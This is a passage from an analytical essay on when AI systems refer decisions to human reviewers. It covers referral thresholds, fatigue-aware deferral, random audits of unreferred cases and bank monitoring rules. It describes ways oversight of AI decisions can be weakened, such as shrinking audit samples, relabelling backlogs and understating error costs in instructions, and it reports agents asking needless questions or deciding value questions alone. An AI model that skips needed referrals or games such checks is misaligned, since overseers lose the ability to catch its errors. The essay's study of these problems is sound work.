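| GPT-5 | nano: 91%; mini: 53% |
| Llama | 3.3 70B: above 100%; 4 Maverick: 92% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B: above 100%; Small 24B: 85% |

Given a prediction with a 70% chance of being right, two of these eight models would usually act on it and the other six would usually refer it. A model's size and family don't predict which it will do. The larger Qwen model refers more readily than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model refers much less readily than its smaller version.

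The models also misjudge their own accuracy, and do so on different kinds of cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it referred cases when it had no hint. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimate of 80% and a true accuracy of 78%. But its estimate was 38 percentage points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of comments, so a single correction to its threshold can't fix both errors.

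When a deployer replaces one model with another, matching the old referral rate can change which cases reach humans. Suppose the old model refers 60 of 1,000 daily appeals, 40 about hate speech and 20 about spam. The new model refers 120, 30 about hate speech and 90 about spam. To get back to 60, the deployer tightens the instructions until the new model refers half as many of each kind, leaving 15 about hate speech and 45 about spam. The referral rate is 6% again, but hate speech referrals have fallen from 40 to 15, and at least 25 of the 60 are appeals the old model would not have referred. The deployer could detect this by comparing the two models' lists of referred appeals, but not from the referral rate alone.

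### Changing the threshold with instructions

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also tried telling models that a wrong decision costs four times as much as a referral. By the cost rule, the model should then refer whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. They measured how often two models made the choice that this rule recommends:

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No extra instructions | 62.0% | 64.7% |
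| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Told the costs, with more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Reasoning alone didn't help the Qwen model because its predictions improved but it also referred fewer cases. Training worked better than either instruction. The researchers fine-tuned the same model on worked examples that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error and compare the result with the cost of a referral. The model then made almost perfect choices, even on the film ratings, which weren't in the training data.

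Without the hint, the fine-tuned model made up a figure for its own accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. Its choices about whether to refer were still right about 84% of the time overall. They were right only 48% to 68% of the time when an error counted as four times as bad as a referral, because the right choice then depends on the exact accuracy. The model had learned how to use an accuracy figure to decide when to refer, but it had not learned its own accuracy, and in most deployments nobody can supply that figure.

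A model that so closely follows what it is told about the relative harm of errors and referrals also makes a workload target easy to meet. If there are too many referrals, the deployer can tell the model that an error is only twice as bad as a referral, which lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. Errors are as harmful as before, but the instructions now understate that harm, and a later reader may take the false figure for somebody's considered judgement.

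A deployer can also limit how often an agent may ask questions, instead of setting penalties. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models on customer-service tasks. Simulated customers began with a vague request and gave details only when asked. The instructions limited the agent to one, two or three questions, and the software refused any more. These questions ask for clarification and don't hand over the decision, but the cap rations people's attention as a cap on referrals would.

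| Cap | Cut in the cost to customers' attention | Share of total score kept | Share of the benefit of asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 92% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 94% | 80% |

The last two columns show the same loss. With unlimited questions the agents scored 49.4 out of 100, and with none they would have scored about 35.5, since many tasks need no question. A cap of one question lowered the score by 7.1 points, a seventh of the total but half of what the questions added. A deployer who reports only the total score will understate how much a cap harms the customers who needed to be asked something.

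Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on customers' attention by only 16%, so a deployer who needs a firm limit has a reason to set a hard cap on questions. But the right cap depends on the model. On telecom tasks without a cap, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When using customers' attention carried a modest penalty, the three models that asked most efficiently did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

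Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues also scored how worthwhile each question was, and they warn that such a score misses questions that an agent should have asked but didn't. In the shopping tasks, customers held back an average of 7.1 requirements, and agents discovered only 31% of them even with no cap. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) therefore measures both the share of an agent's questions that were relevant and the share of obstacles that its questions resolved. In April 2026, no model scored consistently high on both.

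### Building a target into training

Developers can also build the workload target into training. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) train a system to choose whether the software or a simulated expert will classify each image in a series. The expert's accuracy rises slightly at first, then falls as their workload accumulates. The system earns a point for every correct answer, whether it comes from the software or the expert, and loses points if the expert's share of the images falls outside a set band. To give the expert about 60% of the images, the researchers set the band at 55% to 65%.

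The system has one penalty rate for referring too much and another for referring too little. After each round of training, the rates change as follows, though neither can fall below zero:

upper rate = old upper rate + step × (share referred − 0.65)

lower rate = old lower rate + step × (0.55 − share referred)

As an invented example, suppose the target range is 55% to 65%, both penalty rates start at 0.02, and the step is 0.1. If the system refers 75% of the images, the upper rate rises to 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.03 and the lower rate falls to zero. The penalty for referring too much is now larger, so the system refers less. If it then refers only 50%, the upper rate falls to 0.03 − 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 and the lower rate rises to 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, so the system refers more again.

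These updates depend on the number of referrals, not on the images. If the software were unreliable on 80% of the images, the upper penalty would still push referrals down towards 65%. If only 10% needed an expert, the lower penalty would push referrals up towards 55%.

The rates stop changing when training ends, so a harder mix of cases could later take the system outside its band. Retraining it to restore the old share would amount to moving a threshold to meet a quota, but would leave less of a trace. An auditor can see that a threshold moved from 0.75 in March to 0.60 in April, but the trained system's rule is contained in the weights of a neural network.

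### Queues, shares and consultation budgets

Other methods price each referral according to how busy the reviewers are. In the main experiments by Saketos and colleagues, a wrong answer costs 1, a review costs 0.25, and each round that a case spends waiting costs 0.03. The expert finishes a case in 35% of rounds, or one about every 2.9 rounds. The rule is simplest in the last round, when a referral can't delay any later cases. If b cases are already waiting, the system should refer a new one when its chance of answering correctly is below

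0.75 − 0.03 × ((b + 1)/0.35 − 1)

The threshold is 0.69 when the queue is empty, 0.44 when three cases are waiting and 0.09 when seven are. With eight waiting, the queue is full and the system can't refer at all. An answer with a 50% chance of being right therefore goes to the expert if two cases are waiting, but not if three are. In earlier rounds the thresholds can only be lower, because a referral may also delay cases that have yet to arrive.

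The method in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) fixes in advance the share of cases that each human or AI system receives, such as 10% for a reviewer and 90% for the software. It keeps a running count for the reviewer, which rises by 0.9 with each referral and falls by 0.1 with each case that goes to the software. Before choosing who gets a case, it subtracts a multiple of that count from the reviewer's estimated accuracy. It keeps a similar count for the software.

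Suppose the multiple is 0.1, both counts start at zero, and five contested appeals arrive in a row. The first goes to the reviewer if the reviewer is at all more accurate than the software. If the first four all go to the reviewer, the count reaches 3.6, and the fifth goes there only if the reviewer is at least 36 percentage points more accurate. It takes 36 unreferred cases to bring the count from 3.6 back to zero.

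*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a setting that is easier to interpret. The software lists every answer that is still plausible, and the deployer sets how often the list must contain the right one, say at least 95% of the time. The software decides alone when the list has a single answer and refers the case when it has several. A deployer with too many referrals can lower the 95% to 80%, which usually shortens the lists. This saves work, but with a stated loss of reliability. However, the guarantee holds only on average and assumes that new cases resemble the ones used for calibration, so it may fail when new kinds of appeal arrive.

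*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) charges a small fee for every consultation and lets experts' availability and accuracy change over time. The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | What stays fixed | What counts as an error | What changed in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues | Band for the share referred | Differing from the reference label | How fast the expert tires |
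| Saketos and colleagues | Prices of errors, reviews and waiting | Differing from an expert who is always right | Speed of the expert; cases came from one fixed mix |
| Wu and colleagues | Share of cases for each person or system | Differing from the true label | The mix of cases, among other things |
| *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* | Fee per consultation | Differing from the true label | Experts' accuracy and availability |

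Only Wu and colleagues report tests in which the mix of cases changed. Their method did better than random assignment, a weak baseline, and it can relearn who is good at which cases. But each decision-maker's share of cases stays the same, so if the number of unsettled appeals more than doubled in a month, the reviewer would still get 10% of the total.

The budget in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) limits how often the developer consults experts during training. It doesn't cap referrals once the system is in use. The method matches the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the consultations. The paper also describes earlier work by Reid and colleagues that does apply a limited budget to the choice between software and one expert.

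### Tired reviewers and long queues

Limits on referral can improve decisions, because people get worse at reviewing as they tire. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists who read mammograms in a workshop. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, so false alarms rose from about 17 to 28 per 100 healthy patients. In an older study that Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues cite, radiologists' rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings without a break.

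A fall of that size can justify a cap. If a reviewer's accuracy drops steadily from 78% to 66% over 100 cases and the software is 70% accurate on the same cases, the reviewer does better on roughly the first 67 and worse on the rest. Sending the reviewer the other 33 would add errors and cost. A break or a second reviewer would also solve the problem, and a cap set this way would rise if the deployer provided either.

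Fatigue doesn't affect everyone this much. Mou and colleagues also found nine people who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy at labelling simple pictures fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session. Bary and colleagues counted 2,571 people who labelled pictures for that collection. The nine cases show that a large decline can happen even in an easy task, but not that it is common.

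Delay is an equally good reason for a limit. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals, if a reviewer can handle 10 cases an hour and 9 arrive, the average time from referral to decision is one hour. If arrivals rise by 10%, to 9.9 an hour, the average becomes ten hours. Unless urgent cases get priority, a report of a death threat may then wait behind an appeal about a tasteless joke.

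Taking fatigue into account improves accuracy in simulations. Averaged over every possible division of the work, the system of Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues was about one to three percentage points more accurate than the best competing method on each of four image collections. The advantage was four to five points when the expert tired quickly, dropping from above 90% accuracy to below 50% within 80 cases. It was less than one point when the expert stayed accurate and every method had trained on that pattern.

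The simulated experts tire by the same amount with every case, although the researchers acknowledge that real workload depends on a case's complexity. A system trained this way can't learn that ten routine appeals may leave the reviewer fresh enough for a difficult one.

### When a disagreement looks like a mistake

All these methods measure the reviewer's accuracy against a label, which works when a question has a correct answer, such as whether a scan shows a tumour or what a sum adds up to. In two of their four datasets, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues treat the majority vote of several annotators as the correct answer. A third dataset contains photographs, each labelled with one of eight emotions, such as awe or contentment, and an expert who feels a different emotion is counted as wrong.

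Mou and colleagues' method refers a case when the expert is at least as likely as the software to match the label. If 60% of reviewers would delete a comment, a randomly chosen reviewer matches the label "delete" 60% of the time, while software trained to predict the majority's choice may give that label a 90% probability. The software therefore handles the comment itself instead of referring it, even if the site has spare reviewers.

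Tracking fatigue can make this worse. Mou and colleagues' system infers a reviewer's current reliability from whether their recent decisions matched the labels. The researchers tested it on three tasks, including hate speech detection. A reviewer who sides with the minority on several contested comments in a row will look tired to the system, which may then send them fewer cases, even though rest won't change their view. If the dissenters belong to the group that the comments insult, the system could send fewer cases to the people most likely to recognise a coded slur.

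The mathematical guarantees have the same gap. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts always know the right answer, and DeSalvo and colleagues estimate how many consultations training requires on the assumption that at least one expert is right about every case. No expert can be right in that sense about an unsettled question until somebody with authority decides it. As under the plain cost rule, the system gets no reward for obtaining that decision.

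Training could also remove models' existing caution. The models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested referred most of the driving dilemmas, with or without a hint about how people usually answer. A model that strictly followed the cost rule with a threshold of 75% would act on any dilemma in which it could predict that 80% of people would make the same choice. It would have improved by the standard of the training, but the other 20% would disagree with it as much as before.

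### How often deployed agents stop to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses real use of its coding agent, Claude Code, and of other agents built on its models. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. According to Cosmic, a software company, it asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

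Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 turns:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Most of these are requests for information or permission. The choices between approaches could include unsettled value questions, but that category would cover choosing a file format as well as choosing which customers' data to collect. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments or may ask unnecessary questions, and that product features can affect how often it asks.

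Measured as a share of actions, however, human involvement falls as tasks get harder. Across the agents that Anthropic's customers build, 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks. This is compatible with the earlier result, because an agent can ask more questions per turn on a hard task while also taking many more steps that nobody checks. A deployer could therefore report that human involvement rises or falls with difficulty, depending on whether it counts questions or actions.

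Fewer human interventions can also go with better work. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. This is reasonable for code, which staff can run and test. But if an agent decides a value question without asking anyone, the code still passes its tests and the session counts as needing less help.

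## Ways to keep a review budget from setting the trigger

To find out which questions an AI system wrongly decided alone, people have to check cases that weren't referred, because the referred ones can be misleading. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent judged 60 possible frauds and referred two. It had been wrong about both, so its referrals had perfect precision, but it also got 19 of the other 58 cases wrong. The researchers could count those mistakes because they had the right answer to every case. A discussion site doesn't have those answers and can't review every appeal to get them.

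### Random samples of unreferred cases

The site can estimate its misses by below-threshold sampling. In the harder month it held referrals at 608 and left 9,392 appeals to the system, 500 of them unsettled. Suppose it draws 300 of the 9,392 at random and has people examine them. About 16 prove unsettled, or 5.3%, which scales up to 500 misses. The margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.053 × 0.947 / 300) = 2.5 percentage points

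so the site can be fairly confident that it missed between roughly 260 and 740. That range is wide, but it is enough to tell the two months apart, since the 80 misses of the ordinary month would put only two or three unsettled appeals in the sample.

The sample has to come from all the unreferred appeals. Before U.S. Bank abandoned its tests, it sampled only cases just below its limits, so it learned little about cases further below them.

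The main drawback is that 300 reviews take up half the site's monthly capacity. If they replace the 300 lowest-ranked referrals, reviewers find 16 unsettled appeals but miss about 200 others. The site could instead sample 50 appeals a month and pool six months of results, but it would then be slow to notice a new kind of appeal.

Some banks already sample this way. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises the city's banks, describes one of them in *Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024). A machine-learning model scores the bank's money-laundering alerts, staff review the high-risk ones, and the system closes the rest. Staff then check a sample of the closed alerts, and the bank tracks what percentage the system closed wrongly. The HKMA doesn't give that percentage.

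A first sample can also show which records to check next. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) reports an audit of 350 LinkedIn records that a language model had labelled. The auditors found 62 misses and 8 false positives, so the method directed the second round of checks at records the model had not flagged. When the model included a rule about location, there were 28 misses and 12 false positives, and the second round covered both flagged and unflagged records.

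The easiest way to game a sample is to shrink it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a proposal for checking whether researchers understand work that AI did for them, calculates that 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail. The site's miss rate is only 5.3%, so a sample of 17 would contain no unsettled appeal about 39% of the time. A manager could then truthfully report that the audit found nothing, a result compatible with a miss rate of up to 16%, or about 1,500 appeals. Publishing this upper limit with the result would remove most of the benefit of shrinking the sample. Someone outside the team should also draw the cases and mix them into the ordinary queue so reviewers can't treat them differently.

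### Several reviewers for each sampled case

A single verdict can't show whether an appeal is unsettled, so each sampled appeal needs several reviewers, and even five may be too few. Suppose one person in ten dissents on a plain appeal and people split evenly on an unsettled one. If the site counts an appeal as unsettled when at least two of five reviewers dissent from the majority, the test flags 62% of the unsettled appeals but also 8% of the plain ones. Plain appeals are far more common, so in the sample of 300 the test would flag 10 unsettled appeals and 23 plain ones, and the site would estimate about 1,030 misses instead of 500. With 15 reviewers and a cutoff of five dissenters, the estimate would be about 550.

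Having fifteen reviewers judge each of 300 appeals would take 4,500 judgements. The site could start with three reviewers per appeal and add twelve more only when those three disagree, which would take about 2,000 judgements. It would then have to correct for evenly split appeals, because three reviewers would agree by chance on a quarter of them.

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) similarly suggests assigning more people to items likely to divide opinion and fewer to those with a strong consensus. But its models often underestimated disagreement on the most divisive items, so the first few human ratings are a safer way to decide which items need more raters than a model's forecast.

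Research on rating data gives only a rough guide to how many reviewers to use. In simulations based on real datasets, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that five to ten ratings per item are often too few to show reliably which of two models is better. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number for one toxicity dataset rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis allowed for distinct groups of raters. By contrast, *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) found that for image annotation, the gains from adding people flatten after six to eight. People who mark objects in a picture are mostly aiming at the same answer, so this result probably doesn't carry over to judging jokes about minorities.

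### A threshold that follows the misses

Sampling can also control the threshold directly. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, propose reviewing every case whose confidence is below a threshold and spot-checking the others at random. Each time a reviewer finds an error, the threshold moves. Let α be the share of errors that the deployer will allow to escape review, γ the chance of a spot check and η the size of the steps:

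change after an error below the threshold = −η × α

change after an error found by a spot check = +η × (1 − γ − α)/γ

With α at 20%, γ at 5% and η at 0.01, each error below the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.002, and each error found by a spot check raises it by 0.15. One spot-check error therefore offsets 75 errors below the threshold. At a spot-check rate of 5%, that one error represents about 20 errors above the threshold, 19 of which nobody reviewed. The total is then 95 errors (75 below the threshold and 20 above), and the 19 unreviewed ones are 20% of it, which equals α.

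Unlike a quota, this rule fixes the share of misses and lets the number of reviews vary. Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape differs from α by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors, however bad the confidence score is. A poor score leads to more reviews instead of more misses. But with these settings, the bound shrinks to one percentage point only after 12,000 errors, which would take the site a year even if every month brought 1,000 unsettled appeals.

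The method has worked on recorded data, including unsafe chatbot replies and news articles labelled by political leaning. The share of errors that escaped review stayed close to the target, though two of the three versions slightly exceeded it on one safety benchmark. The proof assumes that reviewers are always right. On that benchmark, the median of five people's scores counted as the truth, so a three-to-two split could count the same as a unanimous verdict. A site would have to target cases that a panel judged "unsettled" instead of errors, and nobody tried that in these experiments.

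The rule also doesn't add reviewers. To hold misses near 20% in the harder month, the site would have to use its old threshold, which refers 1,070 appeals, and do about 450 spot checks. That is about 1,500 reviews, but the site can do only 608.

### Marking a case and reviewing it as separate decisions

The site can leave the trigger alone and stay within its review capacity if it decides separately which appeals need a person and which get one now. The trigger marks 1,070 appeals as needing a person. A second rule, which may take account of cost, urgency and staffing, then selects 608 of them for review now. The other 462 go into a recorded backlog. About 300 of those are unsettled and still have no human decision, but the site now knows which appeals are waiting and how many more reviewers it would need.

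Each waiting appeal needs a provisional action, preferably one that does little harm and is easy to reverse. The site might restore a disputed joke behind a warning but keep a possible threat hidden. Deciding which action is cautious is a value judgement, so the people who write the policy should make it in advance for each kind of appeal. The site should also tell the author that nobody has reviewed the appeal yet, and keep provisional outcomes out of the model's retraining data.

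Financial regulators already separate raising alerts from managing them. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the US Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council's manual for bank examiners, lists the two as different components of a monitoring system. In *Transaction monitoring*, guidance on the law as it stood before 31 March 2026, the Australian regulator AUSTRAC told businesses to prioritise alerts by risk, which happens after the system has raised them. Neither document measures whether firms that follow these instructions miss less.

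*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) proposes something similar for content moderation. An AI auditor judges whether each decision follows from the rules and, separately, whether the case is ambiguous. Software may enforce decisions alone only in groups of at least 25 decisions where at least 90% are defensible and at most 15% are ambiguous. These limits don't change when fewer reviewers are available. However, the researchers chose them by weighing risk against the share of decisions software could handle, so workload can still influence such limits when somebody first sets them.

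Cases in a recorded backlog can still be forgotten. U.S. Bank left nearly all its wire-transfer alerts unreviewed. On the site, six harder months in a row would leave 2,772 appeals waiting, which is more than four months' work, and by then few authors would still care about their jokes. The site could let old appeals expire, provided it counts them as closed without review.

A manager under pressure may also relabel the backlog, for example by moving appeals to "awaiting information", much as transfers to the second stage in emergency care stopped the four-hour clock. The site can guard against this by requiring the totals to balance:

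cases marked = cases reviewed + cases waiting + cases closed without review

An appeal then counts as waiting, whatever its label, until a person decides it or the site admits that nobody will. This doesn't stop a manager from setting the trigger to mark fewer appeals, because the totals would still balance.

### Reserved places for disputed cases

The second rule still has to choose among the marked appeals. The signal that saved money in Yadav's tests didn't find disputes, so ranking by cost alone would probably fill most places with expensive errors. The site could instead use both signals Yadav tested and reserve places for each, say 200 for disputed appeals and 408 for costly errors.

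If one more review place for a costly error is worth $3, as in the earlier example, reserving 200 places costs at least $600 a month in errors that reviewers would otherwise have prevented.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, tested a reservation of this kind on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. An AI model scored ten aspects of each paper, such as originality and clarity, and a rule chose a few to consult a human about. The rule favoured aspects where human judgements varied in ways that the AI couldn't predict and that affected the paper's overall score. Consulting a human on three aspects predicted that score about as well as consulting a human on all ten.

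The rule never selected ethics and societal impact for human judgement. Fewer than 4% of the reviews discussed it, so the human scores for it hardly varied and asking for them offered no benefit by the rule's criterion. When the researchers required a human judgement on ethics for every paper, this added one question per paper and changed the average prediction error by at most 0.0071 points on a ten-point scale. The study doesn't show whether the requirement is useful, because a language model derived the "human" judgements from old reviews, and the researchers didn't test whether more attention to ethics improves decisions. Tan and colleagues still recommend the requirement as the default, along with random full reviews and a record of which aspects no human judged.

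A reservation has to be a minimum, not a cap, or it becomes another quota. If only 120 disputed appeals arrive, the 80 unused places should go to costly errors, and if 500 arrive, the extra 300 should compete for the other 408 places.

A team can also fill the reserved places with easy appeals, which take less time and still count. To detect this, the site could give 40 of the 200 to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's verdict. The reviewers will disagree on about 20 of the 40 if opinion on each appeal is evenly split, but on about 7 if one person in ten dissents. A fall from 20 towards 7 would suggest that the reserved places no longer go to disputed appeals. This check is untested, but it needs only 40 extra reviews.

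### Control of the threshold

All these safeguards are easy to weaken if the person who pays for reviewers also sets the trigger. The FFIEC manual says that changes to a bank's monitoring should generally need approval from its compliance officer or senior management, who should be able to explain the thresholds. It also calls for independent validation of the system. AUSTRAC asked for senior approval and independent review too, and the HKMA found that a few banks had brought in outside experts.

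Senior approval would not have helped at U.S. Bank, where the chief compliance officer fitted the monitoring to the number of staff. The person in charge of the threshold should therefore not be responsible for the review budget, and should report the results to someone who isn't responsible for it either.

New York's financial regulator once proposed to ban changes to transaction monitoring that banks made because they lacked the resources to review the alerts. The ban was in the draft of its *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications* but not in the final version, as the law firm WilmerHale (2016) noted at the time. The final rule instead requires banks to document any part of the program that needs material improvement, along with their plans to fix it, and to let the regulator inspect the documents. The ban would have been hard to enforce,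 since a bank can nearly always say that it raised a threshold to reduce false alarms. But the final rule gives banks a reason not to look for weaknesses, because they have to document only the ones they identify.

American regulators have since loosened their supervision of models. In April 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and two other agencies withdrew their earlier guidance, including a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. The replacement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), sets no enforceable standards and excludes generative and agentic AI.

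A deployer can still publish the figures that would expose a budget-driven threshold. If the site leaves its trigger alone and records the backlog, its report would look like this:

| | Ordinary month | Harder month |
|---|---|---|
| Share of appeals reviewed | 6.1% | 6.1% |
| Appeals marked by the trigger | 608 | 1,070 |
| Added to the backlog | 0 | 462 |
| Estimated misses below the trigger | 80 | 200 |
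| Precision of marked appeals | 53% | 75% |

The first row alone suggests that nothing happened. Meta already publishes prevalence estimates, which are a precedent for the fourth row, though they cover hate speech that stays up, not unsettled questions. The measure in the fifth row restrains the independent owner of the threshold, who doesn't pay for reviews and might otherwise mark nearly everything, as banks do when they fear fines for missed reports.

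The budget holder would still decide how many reviewers to employ. If the finance department cut capacity from 608 reviews to 400 in the harder month, the site would add 670 appeals to the backlog instead of 462. As many people would go without a human decision as under a stricter threshold, but anyone reading the report could see the shortfall.
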